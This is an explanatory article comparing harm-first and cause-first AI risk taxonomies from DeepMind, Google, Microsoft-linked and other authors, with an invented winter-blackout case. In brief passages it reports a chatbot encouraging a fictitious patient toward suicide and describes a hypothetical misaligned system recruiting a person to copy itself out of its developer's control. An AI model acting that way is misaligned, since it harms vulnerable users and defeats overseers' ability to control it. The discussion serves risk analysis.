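# Harm-first risk taxonomies for AI: classifying risks by the damage they could do and working back to causes

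## What does it mean to start a risk taxonomy from harm?

A risk taxonomy sorts what could go wrong into categories. Risk managers in aviation and in virus laboratories rely on such taxonomies, and over the past decade researchers have drawn up many for artificial intelligence. The top-level categories can be parts of the AI system and stages of its life, such as training data or deployment; kinds of cause, such as misuse or accident; or kinds of damage, such as deaths, financial loss or broken infrastructure. A harm-first taxonomy puts kinds of damage at the top, and its user works back from each one to its possible causes.

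Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and Microsoft have each published a harm-first taxonomy for AI risks in general. It is less settled whether the approach also suits catastrophic risks. Koessler and Schuett (2023) suggested trying it in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, which reviews techniques from older industries for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The suggestion is one sentence long, and most of the concepts needed to apply it are ordinary risk management terms.

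### Harm, risk source, event, risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) adds negative social developments, so an election nobody trusts could count as a harm even if no one is hurt and nothing is physically damaged. For AI, it is more useful to define harm in this wider sense, as damage or loss to people, property, the environment or society.

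A risk source is anything that can lead to harm, alone or combined with other things. Faulty training data, a model's ability to design toxins, and a rushed release can all be risk sources. The term comes from ISO's *Risk management* (2018), which gives general guidelines for organisations of any kind. Many safety engineers say "hazard" instead, and Gipiškis and colleagues treat the two terms as essentially synonymous.

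Between the source and the harm there is usually an event, which ISO defines as any change in a set of circumstances. An event can also be something expected that doesn't happen, such as a backup generator failing to start. ISO's notes add that an event can have several causes and several consequences, and that it can itself be a risk source. Both points make it harder to sort risks into separate categories.

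Risk has no single definition. ISO defines it as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on objectives. Koessler and Schuett use a definition from corporate risk management, the possibility that an undesired event will occur. ISO/IEC's guide defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and the European Union's AI Act uses the same definition (European Commission, *Article 3*). This last definition fits a harm-first taxonomy best because it already includes harm. On a strict reading of ISO's definition, a missed product launch is a consequence like any other, and the deaths of strangers count only if avoiding them is one of the company's objectives.

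The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) warns in IEC 31010, its standard on risk assessment techniques, that combining probability and severity does not necessarily mean multiplying them. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) reproduces the standard unchanged. A simple product erases the difference between rare disasters and frequent small losses. For example, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that kills 60 people and a 6 per cent yearly chance of one that kills a single person both have an expected toll of 0.06 deaths a year. Anyone concerned about catastrophe therefore has to consider severity separately.

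Koessler and Schuett "loosely" define catastrophic risks as risks of widespread and significant harm, on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the world's social and political order. They include existential risks, meaning human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines the term in nearly the same words. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models, sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law also requires the model to have done one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. The two casualty thresholds differ by a factor of tens of thousands, so readers learn little from the term "catastrophic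 risk" unless it comes with a number.

### Building the categories

Koessler and Schuett describe building a taxonomy as collecting the risks and risk sources an organisation already knows about, sorting them into a useful structure, then looking for gaps and trying to think of what belongs in them. The organisation usually wants every relevant risk to fit in exactly one category. Categories can have sub-categories. Aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, for example, splits the causes of human mistakes into latent conditions in the system and unsafe actions by individuals. It then divides unsafe actions into errors and violations, and errors into decision, skill and perception errors.

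The Government of Canada's *Guide to Risk Taxonomies*, for federal departments and agencies, adds more practical requirements. If everyone in an organisation uses the same categories, managers can add up risks from different departments. If the categories stay the same over the years, managers can compare this year's risks with last year's.

The search for gaps is easiest to see in a grid. Koessler and Schuett describe one by researchers at Google DeepMind. One side lists technical sources of misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The other lists two paths to an existential catastrophe, through a single kind of system seeking power or through many systems interacting. The researchers placed published scenarios in the cells, and two of the three cells for interacting systems stayed empty. An empty cell may mean that nobody has thought the scenario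 through or that the combination makes no sense, which gives researchers a reason to investigate it.

Koessler and Schuett do the same with a typology of global catastrophes by Shahar Avin and colleagues, in which the only AI entry was weaponisation. They combine its categories differently to get another scenario, in which food supply chains come to rely completely on AI systems because people assume that machines are more accurate than humans, and the chains then break down. The typology first classifies a catastrophe by the critical system it affects. This is already close to starting from harm, although the typology was meant to cover catastrophes of every origin.

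Risk managers distinguish two ways of creating categories. People build a typology, in the IEC's terms, from the top down, working out the concepts first and then fitting risks under them. They build a taxonomy, in the strict sense, from the bottom up, chiefly from data. The classification of viruses by genome, structure and manner of replication is a taxonomy, and Koessler and Schuett give the aviation system as an example of a typology. Most working schemes mix the two, and practitioners tend to call all of them taxonomies.

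The distinction between typologies and taxonomies matters because of how little data there is on AI catastrophes. Koessler and Schuett noted in 2023 that there was none, and concluded that typologies are better suited to the catastrophes themselves and taxonomies to the risk sources, for which some data exists. Researchers can sort the failures of real AI systems into categories such as bad design, weakness under attack, and capabilities that a vendor overstated. They can't do the same for catastrophes, because no AI system has killed millions of people.

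A harm-first scheme seems to reduce this problem but does not remove it. The damage at its top level is familiar from wars, epidemics and power failures, and there are records of how those unfolded. Analysts still have to reason out how an AI system could lead to that damage. Some harms, such as humanity permanently losing control over its own institutions, have no precedent at all, so analysts have to derive them from concepts alone.

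Classifications of any kind are also of limited use in novel situations, according to the IEC text that Standards Malaysia adopted, because they deal with what people already know or imagine. Ready-made categories direct thinking along particular lines, and people can end up ticking boxes. The standard lists source and consequence as two ordinary ways to categorise risk, without preferring either, and the warning applies to both. For example, a list of harms that covers only deaths, financial losses and damage to infrastructure will not prompt anyone to think about lost political freedom.

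### Koessler and Schuett's suggestion

Koessler and Schuett bring up harm late in their discussion of taxonomies. To cover all risk sources, they first advise companies to follow the AI system through its life cycle, with categories for data, computing power, model architecture, pre-training, fine-tuning, evaluation, testing, deployment and monitoring. A company could divide these categories further by training technique, by the kind of material a model handles (such as text or images), or by application (such as chat or code generation). They also want the taxonomy to include the people involved, from engineers and managers inside the company to users, rival companies, governments and the general public.

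Alternatively, they write, companies may "start thinking backwards" from the types of harm that AI systems might cause, such as financial cost, damage to critical infrastructure, or fatalities. They cite the DeepMind, Google and Microsoft taxonomies as examples of this approach for AI risks in general, and they think that taxonomies of societal risk could serve as blueprints or starting points for taxonomies of catastrophic risk.

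The suggestion comes with no full list of harms, no worked example and no procedure for working back from harms to causes, although the fishbone diagram, which the paper recommends elsewhere, is one such procedure. The sentence appears in a passage about classifying risk *sources*, so the list of harms is a starting point for finding what could produce each harm, since those sources are what a company can change. The three examples also don't specify severity. A financial cost could be a modest fine or the failure of a banking system. A company that wants a taxonomy of catastrophes would have to add a severity scale, a table that defines how much harm of each kind corresponds to each rating.

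The benefits they list apply to taxonomies of every kind, which they "strongly recommend". Without some structure, a company will probably miss risks. Shared categories also help managers and researchers agree on what counts as a risk, so that both can act on it. The company also needs categories to write a checklist, and can use them to come up with the driving forces for a scenario exercise or the branches of a fishbone diagram.

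Taxonomies of any kind also have drawbacks. They take a lot of time to develop (DeepMind's taxonomy for language models has 23 authors), and catastrophic risks may be even harder to classify because they are complex and data is lacking. A fully comprehensive taxonomy is rarely possible. Koessler and Schuett therefore recommend that companies keep at least two complementary typologies of catastrophic risk, along with several taxonomies for each risk source, and review them regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

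None of this is an argument for starting from harm in particular, and they do not compare it with the life-cycle approach. Still, their advice to keep two typologies may be the best case for it. A company that already sorts risks by life cycle would gain little from a second life-cycle scheme, which would probably miss the same risks. A scheme with a different starting point is more likely to catch some of those.

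Gipiškis and colleagues care less about structure. After compiling a long catalogue of risk sources, they concluded that there is no obvious best way to arrange one and that completeness matters more than organisation. This is compatible with Koessler and Schuett's view if the purpose of arranging the list is to help people add to it. Gipiškis and colleagues do, however, want causes and effects in separate schemes. They criticise *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database of AI risks, for mixing causes and effects in one of its two taxonomies, which includes the failures and limitations of AI systems among its risk domains. They propose one taxonomy for harms and another for the dimensions of risk sources, such as intent and timing.

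### One blackout, three filings

An invented incident illustrates the differences. A regional electricity grid uses an AI scheduler to decide, hour by hour, which power stations run and how much capacity stays in reserve. Its developer trained it mostly on data from mild winters. The grid company, under pressure to cut costs, has reduced its night staff. In a severe cold spell, the scheduler underestimates demand and holds too little capacity in reserve, and the engineers on duty do not override it. When one large power station fails, the shortage spreads until the whole region loses power. Nobody intended any harm, but sixty people die and the losses come to $2 billion.

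By Koessler and Schuett's loose standard, this is a bad accident but far from a catastrophe. It passes California's threshold for deaths, and perhaps the one for property damage, depending on how much of the $2 billion is property. The law might still not apply, because the scheduler would have to be a frontier model that had done one of the things the law lists.

In a system-first taxonomy, the blackout belongs under data, because the scheduler's data came from mild winters. It could equally go under testing, since nobody tested the scheduler on a cold spell, or under monitoring. This classification helps the developer see where to act, including which team should have noticed the problem and at what stage. But it doesn't show the scale of the harm, since a scheduler that wastes a little fuel every January would also go under data.

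The most basic cause-first taxonomy, which Koessler and Schuett take from Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, has three categories: misuse, where people intend harm; accident, where they do not; and structural risk, which comes from economic, political and social forces acting on one another. The blackout is an accident, though the staff cuts add a structural element. *The AI risk repository* builds on an older scheme by Roman Yampolskiy, who first asks whether the AI became dangerous before or after deployment. He then asks whether the danger arose in the AI system itself or came from outside, and if from outside, whether on purpose, by mistake or through the environment. Under his scheme, the blackout is probably a mistake made before deployment.

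Sorting risks by cause helps identify the kind of remedy needed. Companies can limit misuse by controlling who gets access to a model, and they can reduce accidents with better engineering. Cost pressure is harder for one company to resist alone, so it may require rules that also bind its competitors. But sorting by cause puts the blackout in the same category as a self-driving car that fails to recognise an object in the road, and puts a terrorist attack on the same grid in a different one.

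A harm-first taxonomy groups the attack and the blackout together again. The blackout falls under fatalities, financial cost and damage to critical infrastructure, which are Koessler and Schuett's three examples. The infrastructure category also covers anything else that could cut the region's power, and an analyst would want to know what those other causes are. An attacker might use an AI model to break into the grid's control system, which is misuse. Several companies' schedulers, each working as its makers intended, might react to one another and destabilise the supply. Gipiškis and colleagues give a real example of this type of failure in the 2010 "Flash Crash", a brief stock market collapse to which interacting trading algorithms contributed. Or engineers who have relied on the scheduler for years might have forgotten how to run the grid by hand, a slow loss of skill that a life-cycle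 taxonomy could easily lack a category for.

Some precautions help whatever the cause. Backup power for hospitals and for people on ventilators at home, for example, would save lives in all of these cases. Someone who starts from sixty deaths in a cold, dark region might think of this early, while a developer studying its training data has little reason to.

The blackout falls into three harm categories, so the categories are not mutually exclusive, and anyone who counts incidents by category will count it three times. Counting harms would be better, since the sixty deaths would go in one category and the $2 billion in another. But the grid failure is hard to place even then, because it is both damage in its own right and the cause of the sixty deaths. Gipiškis and colleagues list critical infrastructure among their harms, while in ISO's terms the failure is an event that has become a risk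 source. Koessler and Schuett allow for such cases by treating risk sources as intermediate risks with sources of their own. A harm-first taxonomy therefore needs a rule for how far along the causal chain a harm must lie to get a top-level category, and their three examples do not provide one.

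## How did DeepMind's researchers classify the harms of language models?

The DeepMind taxonomy also has no rule about which point in the causal chain a heading should name. Some headings name damage, and others name something that leads to damage. The taxonomy covers language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to estimate how likely each possible next word is. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks in six areas. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) condensed that work for a conference and changed some of the headings.

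Both papers came out before ChatGPT. Much of their evidence comes from models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, so they are best read as a record of what researchers could see or foresee at the time.

### How they made the list

The researchers first held workshops and discussions at DeepMind to collect risks that language models had already shown and to foresee others. They then read widely, in fields from computer science to gender studies and political science, partly to check for gaps. Finally, they looked for common themes and grouped the risks into areas. In the IEC's terms, the result is mostly a taxonomy, built from the bottom up, although almost half of its entries are predictions.

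DeepMind's researchers limited their list to risks from operating language models. This excludes most harms from training them, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data. The researchers also left out risks that depend on abilities several years away, so the list mostly omits catastrophes.

### The six areas

For each area, Weidinger and colleagues give a mechanism, meaning the way its risks arise, and the types of harm that can follow.

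Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity arise because a language model reproduces the patterns in its training text, including the prejudiced ones. In one test, GPT-3 linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23 per cent of cases. A model can also exclude people by repeating a narrow norm, such as a definition of a family as a married man and woman with children. And it works less well in languages with little training data. Javanese has more than 80 million speakers, yet nobody had made a systematic effort to build labelled data for it.

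Information hazards arise when a model gives out true information that can hurt someone. Sometimes a model leaks private details it memorised from its training data, as when a chatbot called Lee Luda disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers. A model might also infer a user's religion or sexual orientation from their writing, even if the training data contained nothing about that person. Leaks and inferences may feel the same to the victim, but Weidinger and colleagues list them separately because the remedies differ. Developers can reduce leaks with differential privacy, a family of methods that limit how much anyone can learn about one individual from a dataset. To prevent inferences, they would have to stop the model from making certain kinds of guesses.

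Misinformation harms arise because a probable sentence is not necessarily true. A model trained only on the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may still assign a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat". The result can be a harmless false belief or a wrong dose of medicine. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people come to rely on it.

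Malicious uses are those where someone uses a model to do deliberate harm more cheaply or effectively. The organiser of a disinformation campaign could generate hundreds of texts and pick the best. A scammer could have a model keep up a personal exchange with a victim, whereas in most scams at the time a human took over once the victim replied. A model could also search large numbers of messages for political dissent.

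Human-computer interaction harms come from people's conversations with a language model. People respond socially to a human-like chatbot even when they know it is a machine, and they may rely on it for things it cannot do safely, such as psychotherapy. They may also confide in it more; in one study, people disclosed more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. Designers can also reinforce a stereotype by giving an obedient assistant a woman's name and voice.

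Automation, access and environmental harms depend on how widely people use the models. Data centres need energy, and fresh water for cooling. People without good internet connections or the right skills miss out on the benefits. Writers and musicians could lose income to similar generated work that doesn't infringe their copyright.

### What the headings name

Only two headings clearly contain harms, the one on discrimination and the one on automation, access and the environment. Both also include something other than a harm. The table compares the 2021 headings with those of a 2023 revision.

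| Heading in 2021 | What it names | Heading in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Two harms and a property of text | Representation and toxicity harms |
| Information hazards | A risk source | Information and safety harms |
| Misinformation harms | An event, the spread of false statements | Misinformation harms |
| Malicious uses | A cause | Malicious use |
| Human-computer interaction harms | A setting | Human autonomy and integrity harms |
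| Automation, access and environmental harms | A cause and two kinds of harm | Socioeconomic and environmental harms |

This makes it hard to find all the risks that lead to one kind of damage. Suppose a criminal empties someone's bank account. The loss belongs under information hazards if a model leaked the account details, under malicious uses if a model wrote the messages that tricked the victim, and under human-computer interaction if the victim had confided the details to a friendly chatbot. Anyone estimating how much money people lose because of language models would have to search at least three areas. Similarly, a false rumour about a vaccine is misinformation if nobody meant to deceive and a malicious use if somebody did, although its readers end up with the same false belief.

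Koessler and Schuett are therefore only partly right to use the taxonomy as an example of starting from harm. Unlike their own suggestion, though, the taxonomy pairs the harms in each area with a mechanism, so a reader can trace the damage at least one step back towards a cause.

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski et al., 2023) calls taxonomies like DeepMind's invaluable for mapping harms but too broad for individual risk assessments. For example, a false statement may pose a high risk when a user asks about politics and a low one when the user is writing fiction.

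### Where the risks originate

Weidinger and colleagues also sort the risks by origin, much as a life-cycle taxonomy would. The origins are the choice of training data, the model's robustness against leaks, its basic design and training process, the computing power it needs, people's deliberate uses of it, and access to the applications built on it. Discrimination comes largely from the training data. Misinformation comes from the design, because it is easier to build a model that reproduces associations in language than one that represents which statements are true.

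The origin of a risk is only a partial guide to how to fix it, because the risk can be easier to address at a later stage. For instance, developers can try to remove private details from the training data, but they can also restrict who uses the model and for what.

Reducing one harm can make another worse. Toxicity detectors wrongly flag text by marginalised groups more often than other text, so a developer who measures only toxicity may increase discrimination without noticing. This is a good reason to consider a broad list of harms, even if its headings are untidy.

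### Observed and anticipated risks

In the 2021 paper, Weidinger and colleagues label each risk as observed or anticipated. Observed risks are well-documented problems that need a remedy, while anticipated risks need further analysis to establish how likely they are and in what circumstances they matter. Eleven of the 21 risks are observed, including all four under discrimination, exclusion and toxicity. The other ten, including all four malicious uses, are anticipated.

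An observed risk did not always involve actual harm. For example, part of the evidence on bad medical advice was a test in which a chatbot based on GPT-3 encouraged a fictitious patient to commit suicide. The test established a risk source, the chatbot's dangerous behaviour, without anyone being hurt.

The labels also changed within a year. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues called disinformation an anticipated risk, though they described a student who had used GPT-3 to write convincing fake news. In their 2022 paper, they cited the same episode, among other evidence, and classified disinformation as observed. Unequal access changed from observed to anticipated, possibly because the 2022 definition of an observed risk requires evidence from language models themselves, while much of the evidence on access concerns technology in general.

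### The 2023 revision

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues extended the taxonomy to systems that generate images, audio and video. They drew on several existing taxonomies to build the extended version, which was meant to help them find out which harms researchers could already test for. They did not present it as a new contribution in itself.

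The biggest change was to the area on human-computer interaction, which became "human autonomy and integrity". It covers manipulation, overreliance, and the use of someone's likeness or work without consent. The new heading is closer to a harm because it refers to things people can lose. Interaction moved to a separate scheme as one of three layers of evaluation.

Each layer is a different place to look for evidence of the same harm. For misinformation, evaluators at the capability layer test how often a system produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is using the system and whether it clearly marks generated content. At the systemic impact layer, they look for effects on society, such as a loss of trust in shared media. Weidinger and colleagues took this approach from system safety, a branch of engineering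 that studies how parts and people interact. Testing the model alone can indicate that harm is likely, but whether it happens also depends on the people and institutions around the model.

The researchers then gathered all the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023, and sorted them by harm area, layer and type of output. Three-quarters of the evaluations tested text, only four tested audio, and none tested video. Most were at the capability layer, and few covered human interaction or systemic impact. Three harm areas had especially little coverage: information and safety, human autonomy and integrity, and socioeconomic and environmental harms.

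Evaluations left large gaps even in a popular area. The researchers found 83 evaluations of representation harms, but 60 covered only text, and 17 per cent of the 83 dealt with binary gender and occupation. Stereotypes about age, religion, disability, nationality and social class received far less attention.

These numbers are three years old, and the researchers did not assume their review was complete, so the numbers are a poor guide to what exists now. The method is more useful because the researchers settled on a list of harms before sorting the evaluations, which let them see which harms had few or no tests in a way that a catalogue of existing tests alone would not have.

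### Which predictions came true

In an appendix, Weidinger and colleagues mark each example of a harm as real or hypothetical. By then, at least four of the ten risks they had called "anticipated" in 2021 had a real example, although the old and new categories do not match exactly. People had set up false news websites to influence elections. Scammers had imitated the voices of people their victims trusted. An AI assistant had persuaded someone to harm themselves, and creative professionals faced lower pay and less secure work. The voice scams used generated audio, which the 2021 list did not cover, but the researchers had foreseen that type of harm.

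Other anticipated risks still had only hypothetical examples in October 2023. These risks included code for hacking into government systems, loss of skills through overreliance, and damage to creative work from AI-generated substitutes. Real examples may have appeared since.

Later evidence covers whole areas better than individual risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) analysed 869 incidents recorded by January 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures and harms. It used both the DeepMind taxonomy and the risk domains of *The AI risk repository*. *The AI risk repository* had itself started from DeepMind's 2022 list, partly because the list was widely cited and had been updated several times, and later added an area for system failures and limitations.

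Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents. All four malicious uses were still only predictions in 2021, so this is some evidence of the original researchers' foresight. The evidence is weak because the database covers AI of every kind and contains what journalists chose to report.

The result may also depend on how people sort the incidents. Rao and colleagues mention an earlier study of the same database, by Velázquez and colleagues, that found the most frequent harms under the DeepMind taxonomy were those to autonomy and integrity or those of representation and toxicity. Newer incidents, different categories or overlaps between areas could explain the disagreement. For example, a deepfake that ruins someone's reputation could reasonably go under malicious use, misinformation or personal integrity.

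Researchers still use the taxonomy for comparison. The list of risks in *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of real-time warnings for chatbot users, resembles DeepMind's but leaves out unequal access, lost jobs and environmental damage, because these generally are not visible in a single conversation. It also divides the failures that are visible into finer categories, with separate ones for overconfidence and for false claims about what the chatbot can do.

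### Google DeepMind's 2025 division by cause

For the most severe risks, a largely different team at Google DeepMind chose to sort by cause. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, consider only harms large enough to "significantly harm humanity". Severity therefore determines what gets onto their list, and cause determines where it goes. They distinguish four areas:

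- **Misuse:** a user instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. "Knowingly" has a broad meaning here and includes biases that the system learned in training.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm directly without knowing that its actions would do so.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and a change to any single one would not have prevented it.

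Zwetsloot and Dafoe had earlier divided AI risks into misuse, accident and structural risk. The 2025 paper, which Dafoe co-wrote, uses a similar division. The main difference is that it splits accidents into misalignment and mistakes.

Shah and colleagues aim to group paths to harm that call for similar remedies. They therefore classify paths by features such as who, if anyone, has bad intent, rather than by concrete domains such as cyberattacks. Restricted access, which Google DeepMind applies through its Frontier Safety Framework, works against malicious users. If the AI system itself is the adversary, the company needs other defences, such as better training and close monitoring of the system. A heading such as "damage to infrastructure" would cover both cases, so it would not help the company choose a defence.

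They also write that the four areas are "not a categorization", since they do not cover everything and they overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the company's control. In that case, they would generally combine the remedies for misuse and misalignment.

The focus on remedies also affects which risks receive attention. Shah and colleagues give an example of a mistake in which an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line in need of maintenance and causes an outage. The invented winter blackout would probably count as a mistake too, with a structural element. But they set aside both mistakes and structural risks. They expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and they think structural risks often require new norms or institutions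 that a developer cannot create alone. These priorities are sensible for an AI developer, but a grid operator or a government would need to start from a different list of risks.

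## How did Google's researchers classify the harms of algorithmic systems?

In *Sociotechnical Harms*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) looked for categories of harm that would fit any algorithmic system, because a taxonomy for language models covers only part of a product such as a search engine or a social media feed. These products run many algorithms at once to rank, recommend and remove content. Nine of the eleven authors had a Google affiliation. The paper is for people who build products and know little about harms, and a revised version came out in 2023.

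The researchers define harms as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world". This roughly places harm at the point in the causal chain where somebody suffers. A false statement in a chatbot's output isn't yet a harm by this definition, because nobody is worse off until someone believes it or acts on it. The researchers don't always follow the definition. Their list includes disinformation and data collection without consent, which are causes of harm, and damage to nature, which can happen where nobody experiences it.

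Sociotechnical harms come from technology and society together. For example, a model trained on text from an unequal society will probably reproduce some of that inequality. Shelby and colleagues conclude that technical fixes alone can't remove such harms.

### The literature search

Shelby and colleagues began with existing literature, whereas DeepMind's researchers began with workshops. Between February and July 2022, they searched an index of computing research for eight phrases: "AI harm", "ML [machine learning] harm", "data harm", "algorithmic harm", "sociotechnical harm", "representational harm", "allocative harm" and "harm(s) taxonomy". The search produced 85 papers. They found another 125 sources by following citations, searching the publications of professional and non-profit organisations, and drawing on their own networks. After they excluded 38 that were off topic or unavailable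 in full, 172 remained.

Two researchers read each text and coded how it described harm, adding a new code whenever they found a new kind. About 80 per cent of the texts received more than one code. The team then merged codes that meant the same thing, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and grouped the remaining codes. If a common term was broad enough to cover a group, it became the group's name. The team repeated the grouping three times and consulted product managers, software engineers, user-experience researchers, ethicists and social scientists about the result.

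Two of the five final categories, "allocative harm" and "representational harm", were also search phrases. The search was bound to find papers that use these terms, and Shelby and colleagues favoured them again by naming categories after common terms. They report more consensus and deeper research on these two harms than on others. That may be true, but their method would have produced much the same pattern even if it were not.

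This bias is limited because more than half of the sources came from outside the database search, although some of them came from the reference lists of papers found there. Most texts also described several harms, so a paper found under "allocative harm" could still contribute other kinds. The other three categories were not search phrases. The missing phrases may be a bigger problem. None of the phrases covered injury, accidents or safety, so the search could easily have missed research on car crashes or industrial robots. The taxonomy is good evidence that researchers have described a harm, but not of how common or serious that harm is.

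### Five types of harm

The taxonomy has three levels: five types of harm, 20 sub-types, and a longer list of specific harms. A policy adviser might need only the top level, while an engineer building a test needs the most specific one.

| Harm type | Definition | Sub-types |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces the lower status of a social group | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating a group; denying people the chance to identify themselves; treating social categories as natural |
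| Allocative | A system withholds information, opportunities or resources from marginalised groups in areas that affect their material well-being | Opportunity loss; economic loss |
| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups than for others | Alienation; increased labour; loss of service or benefits |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people or communities | Loss of agency or control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violations |
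| Social system | A system has adverse large-scale effects on society | Information harms; cultural harms; political and civic harms; socio-economic harms; environmental harms |

Representational harms concern how a system depicts people. An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" stereotyped Black women by returning a disproportionate number of pictures of them. A woman who searched for lesbian weddings experienced erasure when she kept seeing straight ones. Software that infers gender from the shape of a face treats gender, a social category, as a fact of nature.

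Allocative harms concern who gets what. Shelby and colleagues cite systems that wrongly denied welfare benefits, kidney transplants and mortgages to people of colour.

Quality-of-service harms are clearest in speech recognition. One study found about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. Some people respond by changing how they talk, which is the extra labour listed in the table. A quality-of-service harm can also lead to an allocative harm. If an employer runs the same software on video applications, an applicant whose speech it transcribes wrongly may be turned down for the job.

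Interpersonal harms include abuse between individuals. In one case, a woman left a controlling partner, who then began to appear wherever she was. When the air conditioning in her car turned off one day, customer support found that a second person was connected to the car's app. The category also covers harms that no one intends. For example, a shop used analytics to infer correctly that a man's daughter was pregnant before he knew.

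Social system harms often build up without any single identifiable incident. They include political polarisation, the devaluing of human labour, and the "flash crashes" that failing financial algorithms can cause.

The five types are defined in two different ways. Representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms are inequalities between groups, whereas interpersonal and social system harms are named for the level at which the damage occurs. Overlap is therefore inevitable, and alienation appears under both representational and quality-of-service harms. Shelby and colleagues accept the overlap and ask users to consider the types together, because people often experience several harms at once.

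### Injury, money and institutions

The taxonomy has no separate category for physical injury, so anyone counting deaths would have to look in at least three places. Physical injury, including from collisions, is listed under interpersonal harms, in the sub-type on health and well-being, next to emotional distress, manipulation and damage to reputation. Violence that someone commits with the help of technology has its own sub-type, and the use of algorithms as weapons of war falls under political and civic harms.

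Economic loss is a sub-type of allocative harm, which by definition affects marginalised groups. Mass unemployment and the failure of financial systems are socio-economic harms, which belong to the social system type. Damage to institutions mostly counts as political and civic harm, which includes election interference, wrongful arrests and a government's loss of legitimacy. Damage to buildings and other property counts as environmental harm.

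These categories work better than DeepMind's in some cases. If a criminal empties someone's bank account, the harm is an economic loss whether the criminal used leaked details or a convincing message, as long as the analyst ignores the restriction to marginalised groups. Under DeepMind's headings, the same harm could belong to any of three areas.

The invented winter blackout fits the taxonomy less well. Its sixty deaths belong under health and well-being, a category that also covers damaged reputations. The $2 billion is an allocative harm only if marginalised groups bore an unfair share of it. The grid failure has no obvious place because the taxonomy has no entry for critical infrastructure, which is a notable gap for anyone concerned with catastrophic risk.

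### Reasons for sorting by harm

Shelby and colleagues considered several other ways to build a taxonomy. Many existing schemes cover one domain, such as social media or cyberbullying. They account for context, but they're hard to apply to a technology like object detection, which is used in video surveillance, self-driving cars and tools for blind people.

Other taxonomies start from what a model does. Shelby and colleagues put DeepMind's list in this group, along with schemes for image captioning. They consider such taxonomies highly useful to people who work on a single model. The taxonomies are harder to apply to a finished product, because it may combine several types of model and much of the harm depends on how people use it.

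Failure-based taxonomies sort the ways a system can go wrong. One that the researchers cite has four categories: discrimination, distortion, exploitation and misjudgement. Auditors can use these to examine a particular technology, but the categories are often little help in anticipating "who or what is harmed".

These are good reasons to have a list of harms, but weaker reasons to rely on it alone. A product team that learns from the list that its speech recogniser may exclude some speakers still has to find out whether the cause is the training data, the model or the microphone. Shelby and colleagues seem to agree, since they offer their taxonomy as a supplement to existing assessments. They deliberately give no instructions for identifying, evaluating or controlling harms, because teams work in different ways. The people they consulted described several uses for the taxonomy, such as linking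 each harm to a remedy. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than measured benefits would be.

The researchers acknowledge that their sources are mostly academic, in English, and Western in outlook. The sources include little advocacy by affected communities, who may describe the harms they experience differently from the scholars who study them. Looking only for harms can also miss lesser problems, such as the inconvenience of moving personal data from one service to another. They warn against treating the list as final or using it to calculate how harmful a system is overall.

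The researchers also concede that a taxonomy can limit what people imagine, especially for new kinds of system, which have few users or studies to learn from. The IEC standard includes a similar warning about classifications in general.

### From harms back to measurements

Three years later, some of the same researchers connected the five types to things that developers can measure. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, describe a chain that runs from a part of the system to a harm:

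- **Component:** the data, the model, its output, the interaction between users and the output, or the full system.
- **Attribute:** an observable property of a component.
- **Measure:** a way to put a number on the attribute.
- **Criterion:** the standard or threshold for judging whether the attribute is within safe bounds.
- **Hazard:** a condition in which one or more attributes have moved outside those bounds, so that harm could follow.
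- **Harm:** the adverse experience itself.

Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of loan applicants from one group and 42% from another. The component is the output, and the attribute is how approvals are distributed between the groups. The measure is the ratio of the two approval rates, 42/60, or 0.7. A common rule of thumb requires at least 0.8, so the bank has a hazard: one group systematically receives fewer loans. The possible harm is allocative, because people may lose the chance to buy a home or start a business.

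A "hazard" here is a condition of the system, while a "risk source" can also be something like commercial pressure to release a product early. The vocabulary comes from system safety, the field that developed system-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding unsafe decisions and interactions that could lead to a loss.

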